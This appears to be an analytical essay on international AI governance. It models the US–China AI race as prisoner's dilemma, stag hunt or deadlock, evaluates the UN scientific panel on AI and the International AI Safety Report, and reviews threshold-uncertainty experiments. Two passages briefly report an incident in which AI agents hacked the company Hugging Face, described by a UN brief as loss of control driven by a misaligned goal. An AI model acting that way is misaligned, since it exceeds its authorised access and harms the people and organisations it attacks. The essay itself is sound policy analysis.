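Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their development of frontier AI or to race. The table gives each state's payoffs in three versions of this choice. Higher numbers are better.

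| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the other restrains | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It restrains and the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the two shopkeepers' game. In a single round, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Yet both states would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If the choice recurs, restraint can last if the discount factor is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, as with the shopkeepers' agreement.

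For AI, the discount factor must also reflect the chance that there will be a later round. Suppose a government values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's, but thinks there is a 50% chance that by then one side will have a lead so large that retaliation no longer hurts it. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low to sustain the agreement. Slow detection of cheating also raises the discount factor needed to sustain an agreement. The remedies for a prisoner's dilemma are to expose cheating sooner, punish it, and reduce what a cheater can gain.

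The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare. In this version, a state does best when both states show restraint, so it races only if it fears that the other will. If *p* is the probability that the other shows restraint, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. Each state needs reassurance that the other will show restraint. Imperfect information may be enough to provide it, and penalties matter much less.

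In a deadlock, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they could agree to restraint only if the payoffs changed. Even perfect inspection would achieve nothing, because neither state wants the agreement it would protect. Compensation would not help either, because the two payoffs add up to 6 when both race and only 4 when both restrain, so no payment from one state to the other could leave both better off with restraint.

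Racing is the best reply to a racing rival in all three games, so a race alone is not enough to identify which game the states are playing. That depends on what each government would do if the other held back, and on whether it would prefer mutual restraint to the race.

### How danger and confidence change the game

The payoffs depend partly on how dangerous governments think advanced AI is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or pause to make it safer. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, on the same scale, so *C* can be larger than 1.

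In a simplified version of their model, the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. A state that races alone can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is how bad a catastrophe is relative to the value of victory. This is better than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 2.3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that value and a stag hunt above it. In the stag hunt, as *C* rises, a state needs less confidence that the other will pause. If *C* is 5, a state should pause if it thinks the other is more than about 52 percent likely to do so. If *C* is 10, the threshold is 27 percent.

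In this version, a deadlock can arise only when one state is ahead, because a mutual pause gives equals the same chance of winning without the danger. Suppose the leader expects to win a race nine times out of ten but thinks a pause would let its rival draw level. Its expected payoff is then 0.765 − 0.15*C* from a mutual race and 0.5 from a mutual pause, so it prefers the race if *C* is below about 1.8. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same point without a formal model, arguing that a state unsure whether it would win may want rules that protect the loser but has less use for them as it becomes more confident.

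The full model of Roussel and colleagues also includes the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They find four kinds of outcome. In one, both states pause without needing to trust each other, which Keohane would call harmony. In another, both race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The third is a stag hunt. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

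Other formal work suggests that the laggard's behaviour can vary. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard holds back a risky technology until it catches up if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that can enforce itself, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

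Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence lead to a stag hunt. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and whoever controlled it could overturn that state's own democracy. A rational government that cares about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. Their table gives 2 to a state that restrains alone and 0 to the one that races, which would make restraint the best choice in every case and leave no dilemma. Their argument requires those two numbers to be swapped. A state should then restrain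 if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above one in nine.

The threshold is this low only if the gap between 10 and the other payoffs is very large, and governments may not see such a gap. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds the system. The size of the prize is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence, while others think espionage would soon erase any lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain.

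*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts instead from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant result is mutual sabotage. This initial game has only one round, so it leaves out the threat of later retaliation, which can sustain restraint between patient states.

### Four views of the problem

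Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the form of governance needed depends on the cooperation problem states face. If states merely fail to coordinate, professional norms and voluntary standards may be enough. If they face a prisoner's dilemma, strong states or international bodies would have to enforce rewards and penalties. The researchers think competition is more likely, because advances in commercial AI can quickly become military ones and because states may turn faster economic growth into power. They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

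Their best historical precedent avoids that difficulty. Under the nuclear non-proliferation regime, a few powers keep a technology and accept norms for its use, while other states give it up in exchange for help with civilian applications. A similar arrangement for AI could work even if the United States and China were deadlocked over their own programmes, as long as both wanted to keep dangerous systems from everyone else. It would do little about the race between them.

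*In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025, *Global Public Policy and Governance*) looks at the failure of the United States, China and the European Union to cooperate. It draws on research into common-pool resources, such as ocean fish, which each user depletes and which are hard to stop people from using. The comparison fits AI only loosely, because the owners of scarce chips can withhold them and one country's safety does not use up another's. The nearest equivalent is perhaps a shared margin for error. Each reckless release benefits its developer but reduces that margin for everyone.

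On this reading, the race resembles overfishing, a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities manage fisheries and pastures well when they set clear limits, watch one another and punish first offences lightly. This experience probably does not carry over to frontier AI. Fishermen can see their catches shrink and expect to fish again next year, whereas a government that hopes for a decisive victory may not care what happens to the common resource afterwards.

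Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, denies that this is a coordination problem. He thinks no major AI power has much reason to want an agreement, yet AI safety advocates keep looking for a clever design that would satisfy everyone. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from others on AI. China could not lead an agreement, because the United States would not join and smaller countries would fear losing American chips and models. Those middle powers have neither leverage nor superior expertise. Governments' preferences are also unstable. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a marginal subject and almost failed once AI became politically important. Leicht expects a slow treaty negotiation to suffer similarly each time another government realizes what AI can do.

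Leicht's conclusion is less final than his title. He expects agreements on AI to be narrow and to come after some harm or expense has changed what governments want. His example is the naval arms race after the First World War, which stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. In terms of the games, mutual restraint had become worth more than mutual racing, and the Washington Naval Treaty followed in 1922.

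Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London institute Chatham House, likewise blame a "fundamental misalignment" of interests, which they say better summits or clearer principles cannot resolve. They argue that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis, citing the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. Because a crisis can also produce bad rules or a disjointed response, as COVID-19 did, they want governments to prepare draft treaties and technical institutions in advance. Their account of American and Chinese incentives is close to Leicht's, whose work they discuss, so the two are not independent evidence.

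Both accounts also combine two different obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. China may still prefer mutual restraint to a race but find the available means of checking too intrusive, in which case a less revealing method would help. Their point about the United States is closer to a deadlock, but it is incomplete because a government that can regulate its own companies still cannot use domestic law to limit what Chinese developers do.

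### What the United States and China did in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that they agreed on a way to communicate about AI-related incidents and scheduled AI talks for November, but made no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

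The channel shows that the two governments can cooperate on AI, but it does not require either of them to slow down. Neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack, whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock. The channel is also consistent with the views of Wilkinson and colleagues, who accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas and recommend diplomatic back-channels like those of the Cold War. The two governments reached the agreement without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. There had been smaller shocks, but it is unclear whether these influenced the two leaders. In one, which investigators reported on in August, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

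The American position on restraint itself looks most like a deadlock. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's statements that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and will keep leading. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump meant to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". These statements suggest a government that expects to win and sees little danger, and a leader with those beliefs prefers racing to a mutual pause. They are not conclusive, since a president who was open to a deal might say the same to improve his bargaining position. His response to a verifiable Chinese offer of restraint would be a better test, but the reports of the summit mention no such offer.

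China's preferences are harder to determine. Mills reported that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", and Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Both would be consistent with a stag hunt. But a country that is behind gains whenever the leader slows down, so it has reason to praise restraint whatever it intends. Chinese companies are also investing heavily. Roussel and colleagues note that in 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

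The events of 2026 therefore only weakly support the stag hunt. Talks and an incident channel could begin to reassure the two sides, but reassurance works only if both prefer restraint, and the American statements suggest otherwise. The prisoner's dilemma is still possible, because two states in that game would also race if they could not enforce promises. The diagnosis by Leicht and by Wilkinson and colleagues best fits what the two governments said and did about frontier development, but this does not show that it applies to national rules, safety research or misuse.

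The two governments may also be playing different games. Suppose the United States has the payoffs of the deadlock and China those of the prisoner's dilemma. Both will race, for a combined payoff of 3 + 1 = 4, although mutual restraint would bring 2 + 3 = 5. If the payoffs are comparable, a Chinese concession worth 1.5 on some other issue would make mutual restraint worth 3.5 to the United States and 1.5 to China, which is more than each gets from the race. The September talks also covered tariffs, coal and rare earths, so there is something to trade, although Wu's report does not connect any of it to limits on AI. The United States would still be tempted to take the concession and keep racing, since racing alone is worth 5 to it. A workable agreement would need both the concession and a way to enforce restraint.

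## What problem would an international scientific commission solve?

A scientific commission can help governments that do not know how dangerous AI is, how fast it is improving or which safeguards work. In rational design theory, this is uncertainty about the state of the world. All five issues involve some of it, so a commission could help somewhat with each. It can do much less about uncertainty over behaviour or preferences, because scientists who review research cannot tell one government whether another is secretly breaking an agreement, or what that other government would do with a lead in AI.

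There are large gaps in what researchers know about AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, listed several in its preliminary report. Researchers cannot yet say whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will produce economy-wide growth, how much AI raises the risk that a terrorist group could start a pandemic, or whether existing AI rules work in practice. Ho and colleagues write that experts even disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. Ho and colleagues also argue that without an accepted account of how the technology may develop, governments will find it hard to act before a risk materializes.

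### Pooled knowledge and a trusted source

Conjecture C2 links this uncertainty to centralization, and one reason is cost. Suppose an assessment of frontier AI costs 10 units and is worth 2 to each of 30 governments. None would pay for it alone, but if all 30 share the cost, each pays a third of a unit and gains about 1.7 units overall. Pooling is especially useful for AI because, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

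A published assessment is a best-effort public good, so a single government that values it enough may fund most of the work. Britain did something like this when it commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on general-purpose AI. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term home. The UN panel relies on voluntary contributions, which have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organization.

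The other reason to centralize is trust. A government that leads in AI benefits if others believe the technology is safe, while one that is behind benefits if the leader believes it is dangerous. Each therefore has reason to doubt the other's claims, even true ones. Both would find it harder to dismiss a commission's findings if their own scientists had helped write them.

A commission that reviews published research can provide only part of this benefit, because much of the relevant evidence is secret. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, point out that companies own much of the latest data on frontier systems and that competition may bias what they share. The first safety report had no way to use proprietary or classified data. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' data and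 remove sensitive details before passing it on. Without intermediaries or something similar, a commission will pool public scientific knowledge, but companies and governments that know more can still withhold it.

### Why uncertain governments want a veto

Conjecture V3 supports the opposite conclusion. A government that cannot predict the scientists' findings does not know whether others will later use them to demand expensive action from it. It therefore has a reason to insist on approving the report's text, even though the report is not binding.

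The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) illustrates both conjectures. Its scientists do the laborious work of assessing the research once for everybody. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Governments then control the summary for policymakers, which representatives of 195 member states approve line by line. Because the IPCC works by consensus, a determined minority can hold up a sentence. However, any change governments propose must be consistent with the underlying scientific report.

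Approval gives the findings political weight because a government that has accepted a sentence about the climate cannot easily call it foreign propaganda in the next negotiation. Pouget and colleagues credit the procedure with carrying findings directly into national and international policy. But they also note that a full cycle usually takes five to seven years, and that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized.

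A five-year delay would be much more damaging for AI. ChatGPT did not exist in July 2021, five years before the UN panel published its preliminary report.

Some scientific bodies give governments less control than the IPCC does. At IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, governments still approve the summaries but usually examine them less closely, and an assessment takes about three years. Its assessments may also use local knowledge and studies that have not been peer reviewed. The UN's committee on atomic radiation gives governments even less control. They supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but do not approve the result. Pouget and colleagues think this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has scientists from only 31 countries. They doubt it would suit AI, which is changing quickly and matters far more to national economies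 and security.

### Thin science and political pressure

In their 2023 proposal, Ho and colleagues identified two difficulties for a commission. One is that there is little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to assess. They suggested that the commission could help produce more by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and writing a shared conceptual framework, as IPBES did for biodiversity.

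They also worried about politicization, and wanted to clearly separate the experts who assess the evidence from the policymakers who act on it. That separation is harder to maintain when there is little established science. A government that disputes a forecast about AI can usually find a respectable expert who agrees with it, whereas climate findings have a large, established discipline behind them. Ho and colleagues warn that AI has no comparable discipline to protect the results from political interests if governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC.

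Broad representation can make the commission more legitimate but may also make agreement harder. Much of the relevant expertise is where companies build the models, chiefly in the United States and China. A commission of the people who know the most advanced models best would therefore seem to most governments to represent only two countries, and many of its members would have worked for the companies whose products they were assessing. A commission drawn evenly from every region would be more widely acceptable but might know less about unreleased systems. Ho and colleagues did not resolve this problem. They judged a commission worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubted that one with broad political representation could build scientific consensus, and thought less formal advisory panels might respond faster.

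The research has grown since 2023 but is still thin by the IPCC's standards. The UN panel's preliminary report lists 386 references, including preprints, company documents and news stories. That is partly because the panel wrote the report in three months.

### Two reports or one?

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could be fast, rigorous, politically accepted and globally inclusive at once, so they proposed dividing the work. Their paper followed a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024, while the UN was still negotiating over its panel.

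The UN would produce reports on the model of the IPCC, with scientists and governments writing them together over several years. These reports would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, because many countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. A separate body of independent academics would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems, with little input from governments. It would continue the British-led report, but with a permanent home and wider participation.

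The paper found none of the three possible hosts for the independent report ideal. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but few members, and China was not one of them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had long experience of producing annual reports but a reputation as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive but had less reliable funding. Whichever host was chosen, the paper recommended links between the two reports, such as shared advisers and a formal agreement that the UN would use the independent report. It also noted the risk that close ties could let delays or political disputes in one report spread to the other.

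The proposal would in effect address the conflict between C2 and V3 by giving governments their veto over a slow, broad report while leaving scientists free to write a separate report that is fast and narrow.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to reconcile the conjectures within one institution. Independent experts would draft an annual report, and a council of 40 member states would review it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take two thirds of the council, or 27 states if all 40 voted. A single government could therefore object to a finding but not delete it. But the council would also have to approve the final report by two thirds, so 14 states could together block it. Robert Trager also worked on the 2023 proposal and on the Carnegie and Oxford paper.

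### What the UN created

The UN made its scientific panel more independent than either paper had recommended. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution set up a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesize existing research in an annual report, and in shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. Their reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and may not cover military AI.

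More than 2,600 candidates responded to an open call, and two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, excludes UN employees and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The United States and China have two members each. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. They are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The Inquirer reported that an American official complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

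The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report's central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may not get it until it is too late. It also estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. Besides safety, the report covers health, farming, jobs, culture and children's rights.

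The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and covered how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In a press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel separated what the incident demonstrated from what more capable agents might do later. It did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control.

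The incident took place between May and July, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), so the panel assessed it within a few months. It released the brief unedited so that world leaders would have it at their annual meeting in New York. A body that needed 195 governments to approve each line could not have worked this quickly.

### The International AI Safety Report

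The other existing body grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned the report and asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers also published two shorter updates in autumn 2025, one on capabilities and one on technical safeguards.

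The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes itself as a synthesis of evidence that makes no policy recommendations. More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists, companies and civil society groups commented on drafts, as did an advisory panel of members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The published list of those countries includes China and India but not the United States. The advisers could give only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the text.

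The rules for handling disagreement date from the first report. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair tries to reach consensus with the advisory panel and makes the final decision if that fails. Advisers who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's representative did this in the interim report, objecting that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". Readers can therefore see who objected and why, and the objection did not delay publication.

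The UN panel instead calls its preliminary report a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. This also avoids giving individual members a veto, but readers cannot tell from such a general disclaimer which findings a member rejected. Ireland's footnote is more informative for governments trying to judge how settled the science is.

### How the two bodies compare with the prediction

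The conjectures predict that institutions facing uncertainty about the state of the world will be more centralized, give each member more control and be more flexible. None of the conjectures links this uncertainty to membership, but a body that rivals are supposed to trust needs experts from both sides. Independence is not one of the theory's five design features, but it matters here because of the second reason for centralizing, since a source that one government or company can influence is no more trustworthy than that government or company.

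| Feature | Form the theory suggests | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Experts from rival states, and wide enough for others to accept | 40 experts from all five UN regions, with two each from the United States and China | Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and organizations, including China but not the United States |
| Control | A say for each government over the text | Governments appoint members and can reconsider the mandate, but do not approve findings | Governments nominate advisers, but the chair and writers decide |
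| Speed | Frequent revision as knowledge improves | A report each year, with briefs in between | A report about once a year, with occasional updates |
| Independence | No government or company able to distort the findings | Members promise not to take instructions from anyone | Writers have full discretion, but one government commissions the report and helps to run it |

Both bodies fit the predictions for centralization and flexibility well, but they contradict V3, which predicts that states keep more control when they are more uncertain. Governments were as uncertain about AI as they had ever been about the climate, yet no state has a veto over either text.

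Oweke's account of the UN negotiations suggests that some governments did want more control. Developing countries asked for a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Northern governments fervently opposed any such channel. The countries asking for control were generally those least able to assess AI for themselves, as V3 would predict. Oweke was one of their negotiators, so his account gives one side's view. If he is right, V3 is better at explaining what uncertain states want than what they get.

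There were also strong practical reasons to deny governments a veto. Individual vetoes are hard to operate among 193 member states, as V1 predicts, and nearly impossible to combine with an annual report. Governments cannot delete findings they dislike, but they can argue for a different panel, and they kept some influence through the General Assembly. It appoints the panel's members, hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year and may decide on the panel's future at its eighty-second session, which opens in 2027, before the first members' terms end.

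Pouget and colleagues proposed a slow report with government involvement and a fast one without it, but there are now two fast reports, both without government involvement. They differ mainly in subject. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 safety report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel, and dropped topics the previous edition had covered, such as bias and copyright.

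Pouget and colleagues feared that a UN process led by scientists would dilute the discussion of AI risks and lose the political benefit of government approval. The panel's first brief is about loss of control, which counts against dilution so far. The concern about political benefit is harder to dismiss, because governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved.

The two reports are also less independent than their separate origins suggest. Bengio leads both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the safety report, and the panel's preliminary report cites the safety report. This overlap saves effort, and Pouget and colleagues recommended some of it. But governments should not treat agreement between the two bodies as two separate confirmations.

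### Criticisms of the UN panel

Oweke's main concern is that governments will ignore a panel that is cut off from them, while scientists will distrust one that governments control. He thinks the IPCC and IPBES avoid both problems by giving governments and scientists separate, well-defined roles, whereas the UN panel began with a vague resolution because governments could not agree on anything more detailed. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of all member states that decides how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. Resolution 79/325 does not specify how the UN panel should make such rules. Oweke also points out that, to allow quick publication, the thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

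He also doubts the panel's independence from industry, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The panel's published safeguards partly address this by requiring members to disclose conflicts of interest and promise not to accept instructions from any government or other source. With a tenth of the seats, the four could not control a report by themselves. But disclosure does not remove a conflict, and the companies' influence over which research gets done may matter more. Oweke notes that industry pays for much AI research and steers it towards commercial uses, and a panel that only synthesizes existing research will inherit that bias whoever its members are.

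The UN itself is another possible source of influence. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and governments wanted to limit them to administrative support. The secretariat nevertheless includes rapporteurs from several agencies that have their own interests in AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that the staff who help with drafting report to the panel on matters of substance, and that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

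In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the definition of AI in the UN panel's preliminary report. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". It dropped those words in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act retained only the idea that people design a system to have some autonomy. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio believes this wording will lead policymakers to look at what machines do and overlook the companies that build them. He also connects the wording to Bengio's warnings about catastrophic risk, which he thinks help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

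The change in wording is real, but its effect is uncertain. The panel calls AI "a moving target" and says it was looking for what different kinds of system have in common. Its definition introduces the subject and has no legal force, and Salvaggio acknowledges that the same report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Still, his criticism shows how politics can enter a scientific report even when no government edits it. A definition that emphasizes developers makes it easier to hold them liable, whereas one that emphasizes the system's own behaviour makes it easier to treat harm as a technical failure. Experts who choose between the two therefore influence who will pay, and more evidence about AI cannot settle that distribution problem.

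## Is scientific disagreement what prevents agreement on AI?

The main political argument for a scientific commission is that governments would act together on AI if experts agreed about it. Ho and colleagues warn that experts may disagree more as AI's effects grow, which would hinder collective action. They expect a consensus to create a shared desire for effective safeguards. Guterres made a similar argument at an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026. He urged governments to develop a common framework within a year and said they needed a shared understanding of the risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

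### A test for the binding obstacle

Experts disagree about AI, but that may not be why governments have not reached an agreement on it. An obstacle is binding if removing it, with all else unchanged, would make agreement possible. The test here is whether any government would choose differently if every expert accepted the same account of AI's dangers, while each government kept its interests, its rivals and its means of checking on those rivals.

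Scientific disagreement could prevent agreement if the AI race is a stag hunt with uncertain payoffs. A government that thinks racing is fairly safe will race. If it learns that racing would probably ruin it, and knows that its rival has learned the same, it has reason to hold back and to expect its rival to do so too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if both understand the payoffs perfectly. In a deadlock, at least one side prefers the race, and better information may not change its mind.

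The effect of expert agreement depends on what the experts agree on, and a reassuring consensus could make restraint less likely. In the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. Suppose experts are divided over whether this ratio is 1 or 5. Both governments would face a stag hunt if the experts settled on 5, but a prisoner's dilemma if they settled on 1. In the second case, a government that had been holding back out of caution might start to race.

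The test also fails when two obstacles are each enough to prevent agreement. Removing either one alone would achieve nothing, so neither counts as binding by this definition. Scientific disagreement could be one of two such obstacles, and research might then be necessary even though it would not produce an agreement by itself.

### Uncertainty in the laboratory

An experiment can remove one obstacle to agreement while keeping everything else the same, which never happens in history. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game about avoiding a shared catastrophe, without telling them that climate change had inspired it.

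The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group bought too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game.

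| What the players did not know | Chips needed | Loss for each player if the group fell short | Average number bought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| The size of the loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | All 10 groups avoided it |
| The number of chips needed | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 9 groups were certain to fail, and 1 had a 7 percent chance of escape |
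| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 7 groups were certain to fail, and 3 had a 9 to 20 percent chance of escape |

Cooperation was not significantly affected by uncertainty about the size of the loss, but uncertainty about how many chips were needed to prevent the loss ruined it. The first result follows from the chip prices. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and nine players buy 15 each, so the tenth player decides the outcome. Fifteen chips cost €6 and pay back €0.75, so buying none would save that player €5.25 but bring on a loss of €15. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, is larger than the saving, so the player has reason to contribute whether the loss is €10 or €20.

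Now suppose that any number from 100 to 200 is equally likely, and the group has bought 120 chips. Buying one more for €1 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays. The whole group gains ten times the buyer's €0.20, or €2. Everyone would like someone else to buy the chip, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

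Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when they did not know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 percent contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When they knew the size of the loss but not the threshold, they proposed more ambitious targets, but 82 percent contributed less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this to climate negotiations, in which governments set a collective goal and then promise too little to reach it.

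The same arithmetic shows how far uncertainty must fall for contributing to be worthwhile. If the possible thresholds span *w* chips, one additional expensive chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1/*w*. The chip is worth buying if 15/*w* + 0.05 is at least 1, which requires *w* to be no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with several ranges. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten avoided catastrophe for certain and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, a range with four fifths of the original uncertainty removed, all ten groups failed.

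In both experiments the players chose only once. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a ten-round game in which players could learn more about the threshold halfway through. The 240 participants played in groups of six, and most groups knew at first only that the amount they needed to raise was somewhere between $0 and $240. Groups that learned nothing more raised $101 on average. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 had no significant effect, while one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 increased the average to $124. Even then, only two groups in ten raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

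Some differences between the students in these experiments and governments made cooperation harder for the students, and others made it easier. The students could not punish one another or offer side payments, as governments can. But none of them gained from another's loss, whereas the United States and China each fear the other's success. The experiments are best treated as evidence about a mechanism. They show that people can still have an incentive to free ride when they know a danger is real and severe.

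### Could a panel locate the danger?

For AI, the threshold might be the level of capability at which people can no longer reliably control a system, and the size of the danger is how much harm would follow. Public argument is often about the size, especially whether AI could cause human extinction. If the experiments are a guide, governments need to know the threshold more than they need to settle that dispute, provided everyone accepts that the harm would be very large.

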